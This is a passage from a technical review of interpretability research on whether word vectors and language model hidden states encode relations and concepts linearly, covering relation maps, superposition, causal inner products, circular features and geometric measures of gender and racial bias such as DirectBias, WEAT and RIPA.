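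This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in static embeddings, where inflection had the most consistent offsets. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since Xia and Kalita went from a middle layer to the last one, while word2vec has only a single table. But the past-tense vector in GPT-2 was also the least successful of the three. A language model may well represent the relation between *walk* and *walked* in a simple way, but it doesn't seem to use a fixed offset.

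### Which relations get a good linear map

The maps work far better for some relations than for others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) suspected that the training data might explain why. They studied GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training text is public. For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence.

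Their main measure of a map's quality was causality. They used the map to edit the hidden state for *Miles Davis* so that the model should name another musician's instrument, and checked whether it did. Across relations, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone.

There also seemed to be a threshold, with causality consistently above 90% once the average pair in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. It made little difference whether the model reached this number early or late in training. Similarly, on the Google set, word vectors did far better on common capitals than on currencies, whose pairs seldom occur together.

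But a model can state a fact correctly without having a good linear map for it. Given a few examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality of the map was only 44%. Stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average in the training data. How the model retrieves these facts is still unclear.

More recent work suggests that co-occurrence is less decisive. Rohweder and colleagues fitted maps for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, a newer model. Faithfulness was 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for people's fathers, and its correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.46. It correlated more strongly, at 0.74, with a measure that puts the subject in a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and estimates how strongly the hidden state already points to the answer before any question is asked. On this account, capitals work because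 the vector for *France* already points to *Paris*, while the vector for an actor seldom points to his father.

The two correlations with co-occurrence don't contradict each other outright, because the studies used different models and different measures of a map's quality. Frequent co-occurrence might also be one reason why *France* evokes *Paris*. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a subject's vector already contains the answers. It reports that linear maps could predict many facts about people, companies and buildings from the subject's hidden state. The maps worked best in the middle and later layers.

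Some high scores for linear maps are misleading because researchers usually check only the first token of an answer. Rohweder and colleagues found that the model's answer to where someone had studied began with *University* for 54 of 91 people. For presidents' birth years, faithfulness was initially 100% because the model and the map both predicted a space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered faithfulness to 74%.

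One of their experiments suggests that the linear map resembles the old arithmetic. They chose 22 countries whose capital isn't the largest city and for which the model named both cities correctly. The map for capitals got 12 of the capitals right. They then kept its constant part, b, and replaced Ws with the corresponding term from the map for largest cities. The combination still got 12 capitals right, although b alone got none. The constant apparently encodes the relation and the other term the country, much as an offset encodes "capital of" and is added to the vector for *China*. The reverse swap worked less well, getting 8 largest cities right instead of 12.

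### Addition in a few dimensions

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, searched for the arithmetic in a small number of directions in the models' hidden states. They gave six models, from GPT-J to a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, prompts with five solved examples and one open question. The prompts covered six tasks, including capitals, synonyms, opposites and English-to-French translations. The hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but for each task the 30 directions along which they varied most accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation.

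Each example has a query such as *France*, an answer such as *Paris*, and a separator, the colon in "A:". Along each of the 30 directions, every one of these tokens has a single coordinate. Lee and Vijayan asked how well the equation

answer = α × query + β × separator + γ

could fit the coordinates of 1,000 examples. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the answers that the equation accounts for. For the three best directions, the average R² was between 0.80 and 0.99 in every combination of model and task except one, where it was 0.65. When the researchers shuffled the answers, it fell to about 0.01. It was low in the early layers and higher in the later ones.

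They also shifted the representation of the last separator in five layers along the three best directions. In three older models, this changed the answer in 96% to 100% of cases, while shifts of the same size along the three worst directions did so in 1% to 25%. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3, and it almost disappeared for products and their companies, where the answer changed in 9% of cases along the best directions and 6% along the worst.

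These results show that the directions matter, but they are weaker evidence of vector arithmetic than an R² of 0.95 suggests. The model predicts the answer from the hidden state of the separator, which stands between the query and the answer. By the later layers, that state may already contain *Paris*, in which case the equation would fit well even if the model had found *Paris* in a much more complicated way. Shuffling the answers doesn't rule this out. The equation is also never used to pick a word from the vocabulary, and a changed answer needn't be the one that the arithmetic predicts. Opposites fit about as well as capitals, even though no fixed offset can map each word in a pair to the other, so the equation may measure something looser than the parallelograms of word2vec.

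The artefact view is right about the standard test, which ordinary language models mostly fail in their final layer, but wrong if it implies that the regularity has disappeared. The best evidence for the precursor view comes from capitals in Llama 2, where addition works once the attention heads that copy meaning have filtered the hidden states, and from vectors in GPT-2 that change the model's predictions. Both results cover selected relations in selected parts of small, fairly old models. For many other relations, researchers have found at most a linear map, and for some, such as stars and their constellations, even that works poorly.

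## Whether concepts are directions in language models

Analogies involve pairs of words, but a language model also has to keep track of things that have no natural partner, such as whether a text is about a particular bridge. The linear representation hypothesis covers both. In the version that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, every feature of the input has its own direction, and the vector for a text is a sum

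x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where W₁ is the direction for the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. Getting x₁ from the text may take a complicated computation. The hypothesis only concerns how the model stores the result. The phrase spread quickly: in their survey, Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Elhage and colleagues expected networks to store features as directions because a network mostly multiplies and adds, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. But a hidden state with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. They proposed that networks use superposition, in which there are more feature directions than dimensions and the directions overlap somewhat.

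In one experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, a dot product with either neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of 0, and the other two directions give −0.81. A network can remove such errors by setting everything below a threshold to zero, as long as few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

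Researchers have since found many candidate directions in larger models. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied a small GPT model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were right 62–75% of the time, but probes trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model's answers focus more on the bridge. Lee and colleagues also list directions for sentiment, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places.

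### Three meanings of "linear"

Park and colleagues noticed that researchers used the word "linear" in at least three senses:

- Subspace: the offsets of all word pairs that differ in one concept, such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman*, lie along the same line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from a hidden state.
- Intervention: adding a vector to a hidden state changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

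They connected the three through the last step of a language model, which takes the dot product of the final hidden state h with each word's fixed vector in the output table. Write u(queen) for the output vector of *queen*. Since the model turns these scores into probabilities with an exponential function,

log [ p(queen) / p(king) ] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

If the offset of every such pair is a positive multiple of one direction g, each pair's log-odds are a multiple of h · g. A direction found by subtracting word vectors therefore also works as a probe.

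It may still be the wrong vector to add. Suppose the output vectors are

king = (0, 0), queen = (1, 0.5), King = (0, 1), Queen = (1, 1.5)

The gender offset is (1, 0.5) and the offset for a capital letter is (0, 1). Adding the gender offset to h raises the log-odds of *queen* over *king* by 1.25, but it also raises the log-odds of *King* over *king* by 0.5. Adding (1, 0) instead raises the log-odds of *queen* over *king* by 1 and leaves the log-odds of *King* over *king* unchanged. In this example, the vector for reading gender, (1, 0.5), and the vector for changing only gender, (1, 0), point in different directions.

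### Why the ordinary dot product is arbitrary

The two vectors would coincide if the offsets for gender and capital letters were perpendicular. But whether two offsets are perpendicular depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we double the first number in every output vector and halve the first number in every final hidden state, all the products h · u stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. The predictions also stay the same if we multiply the output vectors by any invertible matrix and make the compensating change to the hidden states. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it has the same value for all these versions.

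This also matters for the older findings, because such a change could turn a cosine of 0.3 between two offsets into almost any value. An exact parallelogram would survive, since parallel offsets stay parallel.

Park and colleagues therefore looked for a kind of dot product that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French qualify, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* all exist. "English to French" and "English to Russian" don't, because a word can't be changed from English into both languages at once. They call the dot product a causal inner product if it makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular.

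To find one, they assumed that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us next to nothing about its gender. Under this and some other conditions, they arrived at

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For the four words above, C⁻¹ has the rows (5, −2) and (−2, 4). The product of the offsets for gender and capital letters is now zero. Multiplying the gender offset by C⁻¹ gives (4, 0), which points in the same direction as (1, 0), the vector that changed gender and nothing else. The causal inner product thus turns a probe into a steering vector.

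The principle leaves one free number for every dimension, so the solution isn't unique. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 because they had no principled way to choose them.

### King and queen inside LLaMA-2

They tested these ideas on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, most of them from BATS, the analogy test set. They could only use words that the model treats as a single token, which excluded *princess*, for example, and left 11 pairs for gender and 15 for capitals. For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and measured how far that pair's own offset extended along the average. For 26 concepts, the offsets of real pairs extended much further than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between things and their parts, such as *bus* and *seats*.

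Comparison with random pairs is an easier test to pass than the comparison with shuffled pairs that Fournier and colleagues used for word vectors. The LLaMA-2 result for capitals may reflect little more than countries lying in one region of the vector space and capitals in another, and random pairs can't rule this out.

Park and colleagues also tested measurement and intervention beyond word vectors. A direction from 35 pairs such as *année* and *año* could distinguish French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction couldn't. They also had ChatGPT write prompts such as "Long live the", kept 15 that LLaMA-2 would continue with *king*, and added the gender vector to the final hidden state. The odds of *queen* over *king* rose steadily with the size of the vector, but the odds of *King* over *king* stayed about the same. At the largest size, *queen* was the most likely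 next word and *king* was no longer in the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became *woman*.

This is better evidence than the old analogy test in one respect, because the answer can be any word in the model's vocabulary, with no rule excluding *king*. But *queen* was already the fourth most likely continuation of "Long live the" before the intervention.

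### Almost everything is perpendicular

Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object to another part of the evidence, Park and colleagues' finding that most causally separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, so unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default. Multiplying by C⁻¹ strengthens the effect. If there were at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the tokens meant.

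Golechha and colleagues tested the methods of *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park's group had extended the theory to concepts without an opposite, such as "is an animal". They found the same perpendicular arrangement for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, as well as for categories filled with random objects and for an untrained output table of random numbers.

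This leaves perpendicularity with little value as evidence. It also weakens one argument for the causal inner product, that it separated concepts in Google's Gemma 2B where the ordinary dot product failed. But chance alone doesn't explain the offsets that agree. If it did, the offsets from 32 verbs to their *-s* forms would have cosines near zero with one another, and adding the gender vector would not be expected to favour *queen*.

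Another objection is that the theory covers only the last layer, because its proofs use the formula that links the final hidden state to the output table. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* has the same limit. Yet probes and steering often work best in the middle layers. The 99% in the Othello model came from the fourth of seven layers, and a study of traits such as truthfulness and refusal in a 28-layer model got its best results at layer 15. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the theorems give little support for steering a middle layer.

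### Circles, spirals and onions

Some concepts don't fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles, in the right order, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. A circle needs several similar directions, so they grouped similar directions and looked at what each group could rebuild.

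Suppose the seven days are spaced equally around a circle of radius 1 and measured along the direction of Monday. Monday scores 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, and Thursday and Friday both score −0.90. Another direction could give all seven days different scores, but no direction puts every day next to both its neighbours, as the circle does. On the circle, moving two days later always means turning 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. Engels and colleagues changed hidden states in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use the circles for such calculations.

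To rule out features that are just two ordinary ones combined, Engels and colleagues count a feature as irreducible only if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that are never present together. Latitude and longitude might be separate features by this standard, because one can vary without the other. A circle's horizontal and vertical coordinates can't be separate features, because the horizontal position limits the height, which has to be zero at the far right.

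Lee and colleagues list other shapes. In GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, researchers found the numbers in two-digit additions arranged on a spiral, so counting up moves around a circle as well as along a line. A recurrent network, an older type that reads one token at a time, stored the position of a token in concentric layers, like those of an onion. The layers differ in their distance from the centre, whatever the direction.

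The theory of word co-occurrence predicts some of these curves. In Karkada and colleagues' symmetry-based version, each coordinate of the vectors is a wave. For months, the two slowest waves trace out the circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The slowest wave runs from one end of it to the other, and the faster waves add ripples. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the argument to other symmetries, including one that arranges musical chords in the circle of fifths.

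A linear probe can still recover the year from this curve, and does so more precisely with each additional wave. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the years lie on a line. A concept can be linear in the measurement sense without being linear in the subspace sense.

### What would count against the hypothesis

Circles contradict the strong hypothesis if it requires every feature to have a single direction. Engels and colleagues prefer to amend the hypothesis, proposing that a hidden state is a sum of many small features that can each have several dimensions. They say their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

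Other papers stretch the term "linear" further. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) models negation as a rotation along an arc of a sphere. Its predicted sentence vectors had an average cosine of 0.79 with the real ones, which the paper presents as support for the linear representation hypothesis. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes a concept such as *bird* as a region where the values along the directions for "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" all exceed a threshold. The term "linear" excludes very little if it covers planes, arcs and regions.

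The weak hypothesis, that some features are directions, has a different problem, which is that we can infer little about one feature from a result for another. Even "gender" isn't a single feature. Park and colleagues tested pairs like *king* and *queen*, while the researchers who studied Claude 3 Sonnet looked at stereotypes in sentences about nurses. New models also keep replacing the old ones, a problem that, as Lee and colleagues point out, physicists don't face because the universe doesn't change overnight.

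They want every claim to specify its model, place, feature and data. Under their proposed definition, a model represents a feature linearly if some linear map can read the feature from the vectors with an average error below a chosen limit. The claim that the model uses the feature is separate, and testing it requires an intervention. In the Othello result, linear maps fail to read pieces as black or white at any strict limit, but succeed in reading them as "mine" or "yours". The drawback of this approach is that it replaces the general hypothesis with a long list of local ones.

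The definition also changes which counterexamples matter. A linear map with seven outputs can perfectly identify the days of the week on a circle, because each day is the furthest point in its own direction. Lee and colleagues list the days as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but the circle fits that hypothesis if the feature is "which day is it?". The circles in language models are therefore compatible with a linear reading. The strongest counterexample is the concentric layers in a recurrent network, because no flat boundary can separate an inner layer from one that surrounds it.

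In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), the complaint is that there never was a single hypothesis. Yao and colleagues want researchers to specify which changes to a representation count as mere changes of description. Suppose that we multiply every hidden state h by an invertible matrix A:

| Version | What represents the concept | What becomes of it |
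|---|---|---|
| Offset | a step v from one vector to another | Av |
| Probe | a vector w whose dot product with h gives the value | (A⁻¹)ᵀw |
| Superposition | a direction Wᵢ with a strength xᵢ | AWᵢ, with the same xᵢ |
| Subspace | a line or plane | another line or plane |

An offset and a probe are both lists of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-2, but they change differently when the coordinates change, so converting one into the other requires choosing an inner product. Park and colleagues chose the one given by C⁻¹. None of the four versions needs an inner product, but much of the usual evidence does, because it consists of cosines.

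The design of a language model makes cosines between some of its vectors meaningless. Attention compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. In standard attention, multiplying the queries by a matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose can change the angle between two queries but not the output, so that angle is arbitrary. This change leaves the hidden states between layers the same, so it gives no reason to reject angles there.

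### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate two claims that Elhage and colleagues had treated as one. Linear representation means that the vector is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover the strength of each feature from the sum.

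Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are present at once. The number of dimensions needed grows like k log(m/k) if the decoder can be non-linear, and roughly like k² log m if the probes are linear. The k² comes from interference, because each feature that is present adds a small error to the probes for the others. To keep the total error below ε, each of these errors has to be below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have cosines of about 1/√d, and making those smaller than ε/k takes at least k²/ε² dimensions. With linear probes, doubling the number of features present at once therefore takes about four times as many dimensions. The total number of features matters much less, because the number of dimensions grows only with its logarithm.

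This makes superposition plausible for models with thousands of dimensions, although the proof doesn't show that any real model uses it. It also gives another reason not to look for perpendicular features. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover the strengths of both features exactly. This works because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, which is possible even when the two directions aren't perpendicular to each other.

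*Spectral Superposition* (2026) is about how features share space in toy models. It proves that if a network uses all its capacity, its features fall into separate groups with regular geometric arrangements.

### How parallel offsets form during training

Earlier theories predicted that offsets become exactly parallel if training goes on long enough, but they seldom do in practice. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived how parallel they should be in a simple linear network with two yes-or-no concepts. The concepts in their paper are shape and colour, but gender and royalty would work the same way. What spoils the parallelogram is the same interaction direction as in the word-vector model of Korchinski and colleagues, with *man* and *queen* on one side and *woman* and *king* on the other. If ν is the variance along this direction divided by the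 variance along the gender direction, the cosine between the two gender offsets is

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

At the end of training, ν is the geometric mean of its values in the network's inputs and in its training targets. If both values are 0.5, the cosine between the offsets is 0.33, and if either is zero, the offsets are exactly parallel. Offsets can therefore be only weakly parallel even after training is complete, because the data itself may contain interactions.

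Yang and colleagues also found that additional layers make offsets more parallel, while non-linear functions make them less parallel. In Google's Gemma 4, they found that removing the non-linearity made offsets more parallel and helped probes to generalise. The exact solutions assume a linear network whose output layer is always at its optimum, which is very different from a transformer.

### What continues from king and queen

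The subspace version is almost the same as the original word-vector finding. Park and colleagues took many of their word pairs from an analogy test for word vectors, and their method of averaging the offsets comes from the same literature. LLaMA-2's output table, like word2vec, has one fixed vector per token. The closest match between word2vec and a language model is therefore between two tables of static vectors.

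Researchers have also applied the hypothesis to concepts that the old method of subtracting word vectors couldn't handle. The Golden Gate Bridge has no opposite to subtract, and truthfulness has no list of word pairs like *king* and *queen*. For such features, researchers rely on probes, sparse autoencoders or contrasting texts, and success with these methods doesn't show that any offsets are parallel. The precursor view is therefore too strong if it includes the claim that every new direction confirms the analogy findings. Word vectors suggested the idea of a concept direction, but evidence for a truthfulness direction has to come from language models.

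Language models also allow a kind of intervention that word2vec did not. Adding a vector to a hidden state can change what the model writes, though how reliably it does so is a separate question. In word2vec, adding a vector to *king* only gives another point, and a program then looks up the nearest word.

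## Whether the geometry of word vectors measures a bias that matters

In 2016 and 2017, two groups of researchers used the geometry of word vectors to measure social bias. One group estimated a gender direction and calculated how far each word extends along it. The other adapted a test that psychologists use to study people's unconscious associations. Both found strong stereotypes in vectors that developers were using, and other researchers soon treated the scores as a forecast of how biased a system built on the vectors would be.

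### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors that word2vec had learned from Google News articles. They kept 26,377 common words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1. In their view, whether *nurse* is biased depends on whether it is closer to *woman* or to *man*. Closeness to *woman* alone doesn't show bias, since *nurse* is also fairly close to *man* and all three words refer to people.

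A single pair such as *man* and *woman* gives an unreliable measure of gender, because *man* is also an exclamation and a verb, as in "man the station". "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" therefore used ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *mother* and *father*, and *Mary* and *John*, and calculated the offset between the two vectors in each pair. The gender direction g is the first principal component of these offsets, the single direction that accounts for the most variation in them. It accounted for more than half of the variation, far more than the best direction for ten random vectors would.

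Crowd workers in the US listed words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words with a gender stereotype, such as *sewing* and *football*, to check that pairs such as *she* and *he* matched what people mean by gender. A rule that called a word female if it was closer to *she* than to *he* agreed with the workers on 92% of the first list and 89% of the second. The agreement was looser for occupations, whose positions between *she* and *he* had a correlation of 0.51 with the workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the female end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the male end. GloVe vectors from a crawl of the web put the occupations in much the same order (correlation 0.81), so the pattern isn't limited to word2vec or to news.

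Bolukbasi and colleagues summed up the bias of a whole set of vectors in one number:

DirectBias = (1/n) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The sum runs over n words that ought to be neutral, and the absolute value keeps female and male leanings from cancelling out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. If c is 1, each word counts in proportion to the size of its cosine with g, and if c is 0, any word with a nonzero gender component counts in full.

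With c = 1, the average absolute cosine between g and the vectors for 327 occupations was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But in 300 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with evenly spread vectors, so the occupations' average is less than twice what chance would predict. The average is also a poor measure of extreme cases such as *nurse*, which matter more.

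Direct bias also misses stereotypes that link one neutral word to another. *Receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*, perhaps only because both words lean female. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" measures this indirect bias by comparing the similarity of two words with what it would be if neither had a gender component. Suppose two word vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.20 and each extends 0.3 along the gender direction g. Gender contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Removing it leaves 0.11, which becomes a cosine of 0.12 after rescaling, because the vectors are now slightly shorter. Gender therefore accounts for 40% of the similarity. In the paper, it accounted for 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*, and −1% of that between *pitcher* and *softball*. The calculation misses any gender association that two words might share but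 g doesn't capture.

### Stereotyped analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for stereotypes in analogies, with a different method from the usual one. Their program started from *she* and *he* alone and scored other pairs of words x and y by

cos(she − he, x − y)

as long as x and y were no more than 60 degrees apart. Ten crowd workers then judged each of 150 pairs that the program had found. At least half of the workers considered 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as *queen* and *king* or *convent* and *monastery*. At least half saw a stereotype in 29 of them, such as *sewing* and *carpentry* or *nurse* and *surgeon*. So about one pair in five was stereotyped, which is a more useful finding than a single striking example.

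The example in the paper's title, however, came from the ordinary analogy program, 3CosAdd, which can't return a word from the question. When Nissim and colleagues removed that restriction, the program completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with *computer programmer* instead of *homemaker*, and "man is to doctor as woman is to" with *doctor* instead of *gynecologist*. But without the restriction, the program returns a word from the question most of the time, whether or not a stereotype is involved, so the analogy is weak evidence for or against bias in the vectors.

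The pair-scoring method is less open to this objection, but its results depend on its settings. Nissim and colleagues gave it *man*, *doctor* and *woman*. With the original settings, a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a distance limit of 1, it returned *midwife*. Lowering the limit to 0.9 gave *nurse*, and lowering it to 0.8 gave *doctors*. With 100,000 words, it returned *gynecologist* at every limit they tried. The original vocabulary had narrowly excluded that word, which was the 51,839th most common. It is also unclear what relationship the answers reflect. Replacing *woman* with *animal* gives *veterinarian*, which suggests that *gynecologist* may mean "doctor for women" rather than "what a woman is instead of a doctor".

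People's expectations can also distort the results, because anyone who can choose both the question and how far down the list of answers to read can find nearly any bias. In 2019, Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of racial bias. They had accidentally reversed the question, and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected this in later versions of their paper, but when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the new examples, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average.

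### The Word Embedding Association Test

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are much quicker when labelling flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of an association. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) presented the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarities between word vectors instead of reaction times.

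The test takes target words in two sets, X and Y, and compares them with attribute words, which also come in two sets, A and B. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size d compares the two sets of targets:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

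Here is a made-up example in which X is *engineer* and *captain*, Y is *nurse* and *librarian*, A is *man* and *he*, and B is *woman* and *she*:

| | man | he | woman | she | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| captain | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| librarian | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

The average of s is 0.11 for X and −0.11 for Y, and the standard deviation of the four values is 0.116, so d = 0.22 / 0.116 = 1.9. The highest possible d is 2. Because the difference in averages is divided by the standard deviation, d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are. If every s in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.9.

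A permutation test then estimates how likely such a result is by chance. It divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the real one. The example has six possible divisions, and none gives a larger difference. But with only six, the real division would have the largest difference one time in six by chance. Eight words in each set give 12,870 divisions, so the real one is very unlikely to have the largest difference by chance.

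Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors from 840 billion tokens of web text and took their word lists from the psychological studies they wanted to replicate. These are some of the effect sizes:

| Targets | Attributes | People (IAT) | GloVe (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
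| Male, female names | career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |

They replicated every association they tested. The sizes in the two columns aren't comparable, though, because the IAT measures variation between people and WEAT measures variation between words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the paper, likens a WEAT result to an average over everyone who wrote the text, which can't show how the writers differ. So 1.81 doesn't mean that the career stereotype is stronger in GloVe than in people.

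### Word lists and word frequency

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) found two faults in WEAT. The first is that WEAT uses cosines, which divide the dot product of two vectors by their lengths. In word2vec, a vector's length depends on how common the word is. Suppose *door* has a length of 1 and a dot product of 0.6 with both *man* and *woman*, so that it has no gender association in the underlying PMI table. If *man* has a length of 2 and *woman* a length of 2.5, the cosines are 0.30 and 0.24, and *door* appears to lean male. This matters little for *man* and *woman*, which are about equally frequent in most texts, but it could matter more for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

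The second fault is that the outcome depends on the choice of words. *Door* was more male than *curtain* when the attributes were *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they were *man* and *woman*. Both results had the maximum effect size and a p-value of 0. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ethayarajh and colleagues used only one word per set. With two target words, the effect size is always 2 or −2, and the permutation test compares only two ways of dividing them, so the p-value is always 0 or 0.5. Caliskan and colleagues never used fewer than six words per set and didn't choose the lists themselves.

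Word lists can also fail in translation, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found when they worked on a Spanish version of WEAT. In Spanish, words with the same grammatical gender have vectors that are closer together. *Ciencia* (science) and *geometría* are grammatically feminine, and so are *escultura* and *novela*, so the test would partly measure grammar. The researchers replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*.

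As an alternative to WEAT, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). It is the dot product of a word's vector with a gender direction of length 1, and it leaves the word's own length alone. If the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, and one pair such as *man* and *woman* defines the direction, the RIPA of a word w is proportional to

log [ p(w | man) / p(w | woman) ]

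This is the same ratio that appears in the theory of analogies. It lets researchers work out what a word's score should be from the text alone and compare it with the score in the vectors. Here are some results for word2vec and Wikipedia, where negative numbers mean female:

| | Expected from the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
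| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 neutral words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Word2vec exaggerated the gender associations of the stereotyped words but not those of the neutral ones. The proposed explanation is that *nurse* is close to female words both because it occurs near them and because it occurs near many of the same other words as they do. Compressing the PMI table into a few hundred dimensions lets the second kind of similarity add to the first. The exact amount of exaggeration is uncertain because the expected scores depend on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate.

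### Vectors as a record of what people write

The geometry describes the society that produced the text fairly well. Caliskan and colleagues calculated a variant of the WEAT score for 50 occupations and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, based on American employment statistics for 2015. For first names that both men and women have, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84. Caliskan told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the models capture both human biases and "statistical facts".

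Simple counting might have worked less well. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people leave out what they take for granted. A count of such phrases would make *nurse* a male word. Word vectors draw on all the other words around *nurse* and put it on the female side. The exaggeration that RIPA reveals could therefore partly be a correction, since the direct co-occurrences it uses for comparison may understate how female the occupation is.

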